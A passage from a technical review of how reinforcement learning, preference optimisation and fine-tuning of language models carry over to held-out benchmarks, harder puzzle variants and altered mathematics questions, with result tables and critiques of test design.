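| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier and training on chat with a reward model give scores that differ by three problems on MATH-500 and one task on HumanEval. Mathematics training has a larger lead on AIME in percentage terms, but this is only about two of the 90 problems. On AlpacaEval, chat training leads by 31 points.

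The mathematics run raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 79.8, but the chat run reached 79.2 without any reference answers. A gain on MATH-500 therefore doesn't show that training on mathematics problems with reference answers caused it. The two runs could have improved for different reasons, but a shared cause seems more likely.

About 4.4 per cent of the chat run's prompts, or 220, concerned mathematics or statistics, and 24 per cent concerned technology and computing. The researchers suggest that the reward model may also recognise correct reasoning. If that were the main cause of the gain, a weaker reward model should help less. Training with two smaller reward models from the same family gave MATH-500 scores of 78.6 and 80.0, so the gain doesn't seem to require a reward model that is particularly good at identifying correct reasoning.

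Conversational performance depends on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts are mathematics problems and 12.7 when they are web questions. The same change lowers the MATH-500 score by one point with mathematics problems and raises it by one point with web questions. A reward model can favour a helpful explanation only if the prompt leaves room for one, and a competition problem leaves little. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics training with a verifier and 21.9 for chat training, which kept a clear lead.

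### Better reasoning or cleaner answers

The researchers conclude that the gains reflect better reasoning. They had another Qwen model sort the wrong answers on MATH-500 into reasoning errors and format errors, where the reasoning was right but the answer was badly presented. The untrained model made 9 format errors and 133 reasoning errors. Mathematics training with a verifier reduced these to 3 and 98, and chat training reduced them to 4 and 100. Better formatting therefore explains only about six of the 41 extra problems solved after mathematics training.

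The reasoning errors include responses that repeat a phrase over and over, restate the problem or contain stray markers from the chat format. A model that stopped writing such responses would appear to reason better. On Arena-Hard, the untrained model ran on until it hit the length limit on 25.6 per cent of prompts, while the trained models did so on at most 3.2 per cent. The analysis rules out badly formatted answers as the main cause but doesn't separate faulty logic from failure to finish.

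Format probably matters more in the programming scores, which the error analysis doesn't cover. The HumanEval score fell from 58.5 to 7.3 after one pass through the mathematics problems, but was 81.1 after five. The researchers attribute the early scores mainly to how quickly each run learned the response format. The model can't have forgotten programming and then relearned it from mathematics problems. Before training, the larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9 on HumanEval, well below the smaller model. Its MBPP score rose from 9.8 to 43.1 without any training when the researchers replaced the literal characters "\n" in its programs with line breaks.

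Qwen3-8B-Base otherwise followed the same pattern. Its MATH-500 score rose from 68.4 to 82.4 with mathematics and a verifier, and to 81.0 with chat. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, changed much less:

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 54.9 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 56.7 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
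| Web questions, verifier | 42.6 | 54.3 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 56.1 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 56.7 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the small Qwen model's AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points but Llama's by only 2.5. Much of the apparent transfer from mathematics to conversation may therefore be Qwen learning to answer like an assistant, which Llama could already do. The two models come from different families, so comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would test this better.

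PPO on chat prompts may improve Qwen models' mathematics scores by bringing out abilities they already have. Two results suggest this. Qwen models can gain a lot on MATH-500 even from random rewards, and one pass through the chat prompts, with about 4,100 responses in all, raised the MATH-500 score to 77.2, which is most of the eventual gain. But not all training brings out these abilities. SFT lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's MATH-500 score, to 65.8 after training on 5,000 mathematics solutions and to 46.2 after training on 5,000 chat conversations. This may be because SFT trains a model to imitate someone else's text, whereas PPO strengthens some of the model's own responses.

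The experiment did not include a run with random rewards on the same prompts, which would have been a useful control. The AIME results are a weaker test. With 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 30 of the 90 problems, the mathematics run 35 and the chat run 33. On the 2026 exam, the only one certainly newer than Qwen3, the untrained model solved 11 of 30, the mathematics run 9 and the chat run 8. These numbers are too small to show a loss of ability, but they are no evidence that training extended the range of new problems the model could solve.

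### Chat preferences and school arithmetic

Chat training did no harm to mathematics in these PPO runs, but preference optimisation on chat data often does. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced a loss that needs no reference model. For one pair, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\gamma\big),\qquad s(y)=\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The implied reward s(y) is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. The loss becomes small only when the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by a margin γ. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point.

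Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with other methods on UltraFeedback prompts. They started with two models they had trained with SFT and two that were already instruction-tuned. For the instruction-tuned models, they sampled five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to choose the best and worst. They then tested all the models on GSM8K, which the training did not target. CPO and ORPO, two of the other methods compared, add a likelihood term for the chosen response.

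| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | KTO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 38.5 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 18.9 points, or about 249 of the 1,319 questions. KTO's effect on arithmetic depends on the starting model. It raised the first Mistral model's score by ten points, much like the gain that Ethayarajh and colleagues reported, but lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's by nearly twelve.

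DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 26.0 to 40.3 and SimPO raised it to 44.7, but both models lost about 18 points on GSM8K. A chat benchmark alone would hide these losses. Umer and colleagues use the DPO and SimPO AlpacaEval scores as baselines for their own method, in a comparison that does not show the drop on GSM8K.

Meng and colleagues credit ORPO's likelihood term with protecting arithmetic, although arithmetic scores still fell by about four points on each instruction-tuned model trained with ORPO. Part of the protection may come from changing the model less, since ORPO and CPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score by less than three points. In a later version with better preference labels, adding a likelihood term to SimPO raised the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 53.7 to 41.4.

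The learning rate also makes a large difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 78.5 on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt before training. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO reduced this to 77.0 and raised AlpacaEval from 26.0 to 44.6. Doubling the learning rate raised AlpacaEval to 53.7 but cut GSM8K to 57.4. The lower rate therefore produced most of the improvement in chat while reducing the arithmetic score by only 1.5 points.

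The trade-off is also not universal. Gemma-2-9B-it, another instruction-tuned model, scored 87.4 on the same arithmetic test before preference optimisation, 88.5 after DPO, and between 87.4 and 88.3 after SimPO. Its AlpacaEval score rose by at least 16 points with every method and setting. Meng and colleagues do not explain why Llama and Gemma differ.

A model's GSM8K score can fall even if the model hasn't forgotten arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the test's prompt format may not have suited the trained models. However, the released Llama model did much worse than its starting model both with and without worked examples in the prompt, so one unsuitable prompt can't explain the whole loss. Sorting the wrong answers into format and reasoning errors would help to identify the cause.

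### Fourteen sets of preferences

Reasoning scores can also rise or fall depending on the preference data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, separately on each of 14 datasets. Their reasoning score averages GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and their coding score averages HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

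The SFT model scored 47.8 for reasoning and 45.1 for coding. After DPO, reasoning scores ranged from 46.0 to 50.9, depending on the dataset. Seven datasets raised the coding score, by at most 1.5 points, and seven lowered it, by up to 7.4. Truthfulness and instruction following improved much more, by up to 12.7 and 8.6 points respectively.

A dataset's subject was a poor predictor of its effect. PRM800k, which contains human judgments of mathematics solutions, raised the reasoning score by 1.9 points. UltraFeedback raised it by 3.1, though it had almost nine times as many examples. Preferences from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, lowered the coding score by 5.5 points but raised the average over all skills by a point.

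Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using a reward model trained on the same preferences for each PPO run. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning and 2.9 points higher on coding. Most of the reasoning lead came from Nectar, and without that dataset the average lead would have been about 0.3 points. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning when given a mathematics problem, so some of their advantage may come from this habit rather than a new skill.

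These experiments also provide evidence from outside the Qwen family that training on chat prompts can raise a mathematics score. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46 to 58 per cent using UltraFeedback prompts, and to 62 per cent using GSM8K's own questions. The UltraFeedback prompts therefore produced three quarters of the gain from GSM8K questions, although the two runs used different numbers of prompts. Reward-model quality mattered more here than for Qwen, as PPO with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and UltraFeedback prompts reached only 53 per cent.

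DPO on UltraFeedback raised Tülu 2's reasoning and coding scores but lowered both for Llama 3 8B, a newer starting model. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on their SFT data, DPO reduced its reasoning score from 58.6 to 56.2 and its coding score from 56.4 to 55.6.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

Some developers run DPO before reinforcement learning so that the later stage can recover skills that DPO weakens. *Tülu 3* follows this order and reports the 405-billion-parameter model's scores on the development benchmarks after each stage. The table shows how many points each of the last two stages added or removed.

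| Development benchmark | DPO stage | RLVR stage |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −3.5 | +7.4 |
| GSM8K | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| HumanEval | +1.5 | −1.3 |
| HumanEval+ | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| AlpacaEval | +19.4 | +1.6 |
| Safety | −2.2 | +1.2 |

The RLVR data that Lambert and colleagues released covers GSM8K, MATH and checkable instructions. Tülu's RLVR stage added an average of 3.2 points on the three matching benchmarks and 0.1 on the other seven. By contrast, the small Qwen model's HumanEval score rose by 24 points after mathematics training. The Tülu model had already been through SFT and DPO, so it had little left to learn about presenting an answer. Its HumanEval score was also already near the maximum, so that benchmark could hardly have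 shown any transfer to programming.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of open models, gives a stronger reason to keep DPO in a reasoning pipeline. For a reasoning model already trained with SFT, further SFT on the chosen responses from the preference data lowered every score in the comparison, but DPO on the same data produced gains. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses must therefore have taught the model something that the chosen responses alone did not.

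*Olmo 3* then compares two versions of its 7-billion-parameter model after 1,000 steps of RLVR, one started from the SFT model and the other from the DPO model. The version with DPO had the better overall result. It had also received more training, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because extra SFT had been harmful. Each run left out problems that its starting model already solved, so the two versions could have trained on different problems. As a check, the developers also trained the SFT model on the problems chosen for the DPO model, and it did about as well as with its own.

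Developers still use this order. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that goes through DPO before the first of three reinforcement learning runs.

### What a held-out benchmark has to change

Lambert and colleagues set aside unseen benchmarks for every skill in their development set except safety. These include DeepMind Mathematics for mathematics, BigCodeBench for code, IFEval-OOD for instruction following, MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge, and AGIEval for reasoning.

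Here, an "unseen" benchmark is one that the developers did not use to guide their decisions, which can protect against overfitting by the developers. The model may still have read problems from an unseen public benchmark during training. The developers removed overlaps with the benchmarks from their own training data, but the models start from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining they did not control.

A held-out test is evidence of transfer only if it also differs from the training task in ways that rule out simpler explanations. The table compares five tests with a training task that uses MATH problems and an answer matcher.

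| Test | Problems | Answer format | Subject | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | New, same source | Same | Same | Same |
| AIME | New, another source | Whole numbers only | Same | Same kind |
| GPQA | New | One of four options | Science | Same kind |
| HumanEval | New | Python function | Programming | Unit tests |
| Arena-Hard | New | Open text | Varied requests | Language model judge |

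A model can't have memorised the answers to test problems during preference optimisation if the problems were not used at that stage, but it may have seen them in pretraining unless they are newer than the pretraining data. Researchers can also control the difficulty of new problems.

Changing the answer format prevents a model from improving its score just by learning the layout that the training verifier accepts. But a new format can also produce a misleading gain if the model handles it badly before training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 10.1 per cent on GPQA before training and between 15.2 and 20.2 per cent after each of the four runs. Guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The higher scores are therefore poor evidence that it learned science.

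The new test should also use a different verifier, because a model can score higher by learning to satisfy a faulty verifier. The same risk exists even when the new test covers a different subject, if the same program extracts and compares the answers.

A test needs to use a different subject from the training data only if the claim is about another subject. Testing whether a method improves school mathematics requires new mathematics problems in another format and an independent verifier, while testing whether mathematics training improves programming requires programming tasks. A claim about reasoning in general requires tests in several subjects, because a gain in one could come from something that only that subject shares with mathematics.

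A higher score on a test doesn't by itself show what caused the gain, even when the test differs from the training in problems, format, subject and verifier, as HumanEval does from the MATH training. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 24.4 points on HumanEval after mathematics training with a verifier, but it also gained 23.8 points after chat training, so the mathematics run's advantage was 0.6 points, or one programming task. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.8 points after each run.

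## Changed and harder versions of a trained task

Programming differs from mathematics in many ways, so a HumanEval score after mathematics training doesn't show which of those differences a model can handle. A program that generates puzzles lets an experimenter change one feature, such as the number of characters in a logic puzzle, and keep the rest the same. The experimenter can also generate the test puzzles after training, so the model cannot have memorised their answers.

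### Puzzles from a generator

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, such as 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. The verifier calculates the value of an answer like 7 × 3 + 5 − 2 and checks that it uses the right numbers. In Knights and Knaves, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The model has to work out from their statements which each character is.

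*Logic-RL* (2025) describes Knights and Knaves puzzles with two to eight characters, so an experimenter can train on small puzzles and use larger ones as an out-of-distribution test. A random guess is right one time in eight with three characters, but only one time in 256 with eight. Some of the drop in accuracy on larger puzzles may therefore come from fewer lucky guesses.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) collected over 100 such generators, each with its own verifier and difficulty settings. They state that no two generated puzzles are identical, but this can't hold for the easiest settings. For example, one task is to spell words backwards, and the number of three-letter words is limited.

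Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on tasks from one category, such as algebra or games, and tested it on a held-out task from the same category. Scores rose in all five categories, by 2.0 to 11.7 points. But each test had only 50 problems, run three times, so the rise from 0 to 3.3 per cent in games amounts to five correct answers out of 150. Training on the mathematics generators raised the same model's MATH score from 48.5 to 58.2. A Llama model of the same size rose only from 45.1 to 46.2, which is little more than the sampling error.

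### Running a function backwards

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, used a generated task that lets them observe how a model looks for an answer. The prompt contains the Python code of a function on strings of digits and one of its outputs. The model must find several different inputs that produce this output, without running the code. The verifier runs the function on each submitted input, so it needs no stored answers.

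Suppose each output digit is the larger of the input digit in the same place and the next one, with the last digit compared with the first. If the output is 775, the final 5 means that neither the first nor the third input digit can be above 5. The second must therefore be 7, and at least one of the other two must be 5. Eleven inputs work, including 570 and 275. Pang and Wang call this kind of reasoning derivation. A model could instead write out complete strings and test them one by one, which they call enumeration. There are 1,000 three-digit strings, and every extra digit multiplies that number by ten.

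If a problem asks for k inputs and the model submits m, of which c are correct and different from each other, its accuracy on that problem is

$$\frac{\min(c,k)}{\max(k,m)}$$

A model that submits three inputs when asked for two, and gets two right, scores 2/3. The percentages below are averages of these scores, not shares of problems solved completely.

Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions that can give the same output for different inputs. They used 18 of them to generate 50,000 training tasks and held out the other six for testing. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of GRPO for 200 updates of 16 problems each, and called the trained model Mono. Each test set has 1,024 problems.

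| Test set | Functions | Output digits | Inputs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained difficulty | Held out | 4–6 | 2 |
| More Answers | Held out | 4–6 | 3–6 |
| Longer Outputs | Held out | 6–10 | 2 |
| Longer Outputs and More Answers | Held out | 6–10 | 3–6 |
| Length Change | Six others, which add or remove a digit | 9 in a published example | 3 in that example |

### Accuracy and strategy on harder problems

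Mono scored about 90 per cent on the held-out functions at the trained difficulty. It still scored above 80 per cent when it had to find more inputs, but only 6 per cent on Length Change. The share of responses that used derivation fell from 85 per cent at the trained difficulty to below 50 per cent on the three harder sets (all except More Answers). In most failures, the model tried string after string until it reached the length limit.

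The choice of strategy can matter a great deal, as in the published Length Change problem, where a correct input is easy to derive from the required output but practically impossible to guess. The function adds the first and last digits of the input to get the new first digit, drops the last digit, and replaces every digit with its remainder after division by 5. The required output is 424331344. Adding a 0 to the end of that output gives a correct input, 4243313440, and adding a 5 gives another. Changing the first 2 in 4243313440 to a 7 gives a third, because 7 also leaves a remainder of 2. A random ten-digit string would be correct about once in two million attempts.

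However, it differs from the training problems in more than the change of length. The output has nine digits instead of four to six, the model must find three inputs instead of two, and all six length-changing functions use remainders after division by 5, which the training functions do not. The 6 per cent score therefore doesn't show which change caused the low score. The sets with longer outputs or more answers are cleaner tests.

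The measure of strategy also has a weakness, because its labels depend partly on whether the response failed. Gemini 3.0 Flash labelled each response as derivation, enumeration or a loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same attempts. Pang and Wang counted loops as enumeration. They labelled 100 responses by hand and agreed with Gemini on 96. But Gemini's instructions were to label a response as a loop if it spent most of its length repeating itself, even if it began with a valid derivation, and to treat a missing answer as one sign of a loop. Some responses counted as enumeration may therefore be derivations that got stuck, and the link between strategy and accuracy probably looks stronger than it is.

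### Adding one-to-one functions

Pang and Wang then trained a second model, Mixed, on problems half of which used one-to-one functions. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. For the output 341, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 230, and reversing that gives 032, the only correct input. These problems are less like the tests because they have only one correct answer.

Mixed did no better than Mono at the trained difficulty, where both scored 91 or 92 per cent. On Length Change, Mixed had higher accuracy than Mono (25.2 against 6.0 per cent) and a higher share of derivation (91.6 against 48.0 per cent). Two repetitions with other seeds and training samples gave similar results. Over the three runs, accuracy averaged 5.3 per cent for Mono and 21.7 per cent for Mixed, and the lowest score for Mixed was three times the highest for Mono.

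The more frequent use of derivation explains only part of this gain. Even if all of Mono's correct answers came from derivation, at most 6.0/0.48 = 12.5 per cent of its derivations led to a correct answer. At that rate, using derivation in 91.6 per cent of responses would have raised accuracy to no more than 11.5 per cent. Mixed's derivations must therefore also have been more accurate.

More derivation didn't always improve accuracy. When three quarters of the training problems used one-to-one functions, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than Mixed. In a sample of 128 problems on which the models disagreed, it made execution errors, such as leaving a calculation unfinished, on 32.8 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent for Mixed. It also sometimes gave fewer inputs than the problem required, probably because most of its training problems had asked for only one.

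Variety alone does not explain the improvement, because adding the same number of new functions that were not one-to-one did not produce it. When Pang and Wang repeated the comparison with a different set of functions, Mixed again did better, especially on Length Change.

Their explanation for the effect is that derivation makes faster progress. Let p_t be the probability that the model will end with a correct answer, given the first t tokens of its response. If the reward R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then for a response of T tokens

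$$R-p_0=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

In the 775 example, a random guess is right 1.1 per cent of the time. Working out that the second digit is 7 leaves 100 candidates, 11 of them correct, so the chance rises to 11 per cent. Ruling out a single wrong string hardly changes the chance. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but averaged over many responses, its updates favour tokens in proportion to how much they raise the chance of success. The difference between helpful and unhelpful tokens is larger in problems with one correct answer, because guesses almost never succeed.

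This explains why training should reward derivation, but not why a model that has learned it would stop using it on new problems. To find the cause, Pang and Wang used a simple classifier to predict the strategy from the models' internal activations. It could do this at the start of the response in Mono, but only after the model had written out an analysis of the function in Mixed. They suggest that Mono comes to the problem with its strategy already chosen. But the model reads the whole prompt, including the code, before it writes anything, so it could also have chosen the strategy based on the function.

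The main finding comes from one model, which Pang and Wang chose because it could learn the task without mastering it immediately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1 per cent at the trained difficulty, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8 per cent within 20 updates. Pang and Wang do not report whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct also changes strategy on the harder sets. If it doesn't, the collapse may be specific to models that have only just learned a task.

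### Larger puzzles in other experiments

Reinforcement learning sometimes carries over to larger puzzles. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, and the models could then solve some with five or six. They solved about 40 per cent of the six-number puzzles within 32 attempts, a generous measure. They also learned to solve puzzles that needed a pattern missing from their training (A/B + C and its extensions to four numbers), which is better evidence that they could combine operations in new ways.

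Other experiments had less success. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that practised single operations on data structures such as arrays often improved at those operations, but not reliably at tasks that combined several. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports similar problems with SFT. Models trained only on final answers did much worse on larger versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and on a card game with higher numbers or an extra card. Training on worked reasoning improved results on these harder versions.

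The size of the change matters when comparing such findings. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) follows *Logic-RL* in training on Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven characters and testing on eight. Going from seven characters to eight only doubles the number of possible solutions, whereas going from six to ten digits in the string task multiplies the number of inputs by 10,000. The paper also finds that its method made the reasoning sounder, as judged by a GPT model, but left accuracy about the same, so this improvement would not show up in a count of correct answers on the larger puzzles.

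### New numbers in old benchmark questions

Researchers can also change existing benchmarks in controlled ways. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. It generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the model's score on the original questions was higher than its typical score on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

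Contamination is one possible explanation. Another is that the original numbers are slightly easier, which would affect every model in the same direction. The variation between sets is weaker evidence of a problem, because chance alone could produce gaps as large as those reported. One model's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points and another's by about 15, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is 4 points, and the gap between the best and worst of 50 sets would average about 18.

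GSM-Symbolic tests models on longer versions of maths questions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A harder version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the answer to $24. The hardest also adds a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell with each addition. Irrelevant information caused the largest drops, of up to 65 per cent. In a question about the total number of kiwis someone picked, two models subtracted five because those five were "a bit smaller than average".

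*GSM-Symbolic* tested finished models, so it doesn't show what any particular stage of training contributed. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) offers better evidence because it tested models before and after reinforcement learning. It turned problems from AMC23 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME into templates, with up to five versions of each problem. The table gives average accuracy on the original problems and on the versions with new numbers.

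| Model | AMC23: original / new | AIME 2024: original / new | AIME 2025: original / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | 36.9 / 22.7 | 10.8 / 7.9 | 4.8 / 3.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, after | 65.6 / 54.4 | 34.0 / 22.3 | 9.2 / 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before | 33.4 / 27.4 | 8.8 / 7.9 | 3.5 / 2.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, after | 92.3 / 85.7 | 51.7 / 50.9 | 37.3 / 32.2 |

All four models did worse with new numbers, but most of the improvement from training remained. Oat-Zero gained 28.7 points on the original AMC problems and 31.7 on the new versions, while DAPO-Qwen gained 58.9 and 58.3. The main exception is Oat-Zero on the 2024 AIME, where it gained 23.2 points on the original problems but only 14.4 on the new versions. The comparison is approximate because some problems couldn't be turned into templates, including six of the 30 from that exam.

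Yao and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that some reinforcement learning methods rely on superficial heuristics. Their conclusion rests mainly on a stricter score, which gives credit only if a model solves every version of a problem. Oat-Zero fell from 65.6 to 36.8 on AMC23 by that measure. But a strict score will be lower for any model that is sometimes wrong. If a model solves each version 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it solves all five only 33 per cent of the time, even if the new numbers have no effect on its accuracy. A fairer comparison would also require five correct answers in a row to the original problem. The strict score fell furthest for the untrained models, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropping to 2.0, so these drops are hardly evidence that training made models more dependent on particular numbers.

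Changing the numbers in a problem prevents a model from scoring well by recalling memorised answers, but it does not correct for low starting scores caused by unsuitable prompts. Those low starting scores may account for some of the Qwen models' gains.

Altered benchmarks also lose their value once they are public. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and notes that *GSM-Symbolic* came out before that model's training cutoff, so the model may have seen the altered questions too. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates fresh versions for each test and keeps the final answer the same, which saves the work of finding new answers. But a model can still be right by remembering the answer to the original question.

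### The missing test of DPO

Nearly all of this evidence on trained models comes from reinforcement learning or SFT. There seem to be no controlled tests of this kind for DPO or KTO, although several experiments come close.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) probably comes closest to testing harder versions of a trained task. It compares DPO and PPO on mathematics when the SFT data and the reward model's training data contain only easy problems. PPO did clearly better with one dataset, and the two methods were about equal with another. But in at least one training condition, the models were also trained on hard problems, and only the reward model had to generalise from easy ones.

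*PORT* (2024) trained models on GSM8K with preference optimisation and tested them on algebra problems and ARC, which differ from GSM8K in difficulty, subject and answer format at once. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) used DPO on Countdown, but its test puzzles had four numbers, like those in training. Even on these puzzles, DPO on a fixed set of responses left a small Qwen model less accurate than before training. Prasad and colleagues measured performance on harder logic puzzles separately, but they had trained their model on the test puzzles.

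The string task would suit a DPO experiment well. Early in training, many pairs of the model's own responses would probably contain a successful derivation and a failed enumeration, so DPO might discourage guessing more directly than GRPO does. Or the model might learn only that shorter responses are better, since failed enumerations run to the length limit. Testing the model on longer outputs, more answers and changed lengths separately, with and without one-to-one functions in training, would help distinguish these possibilities.
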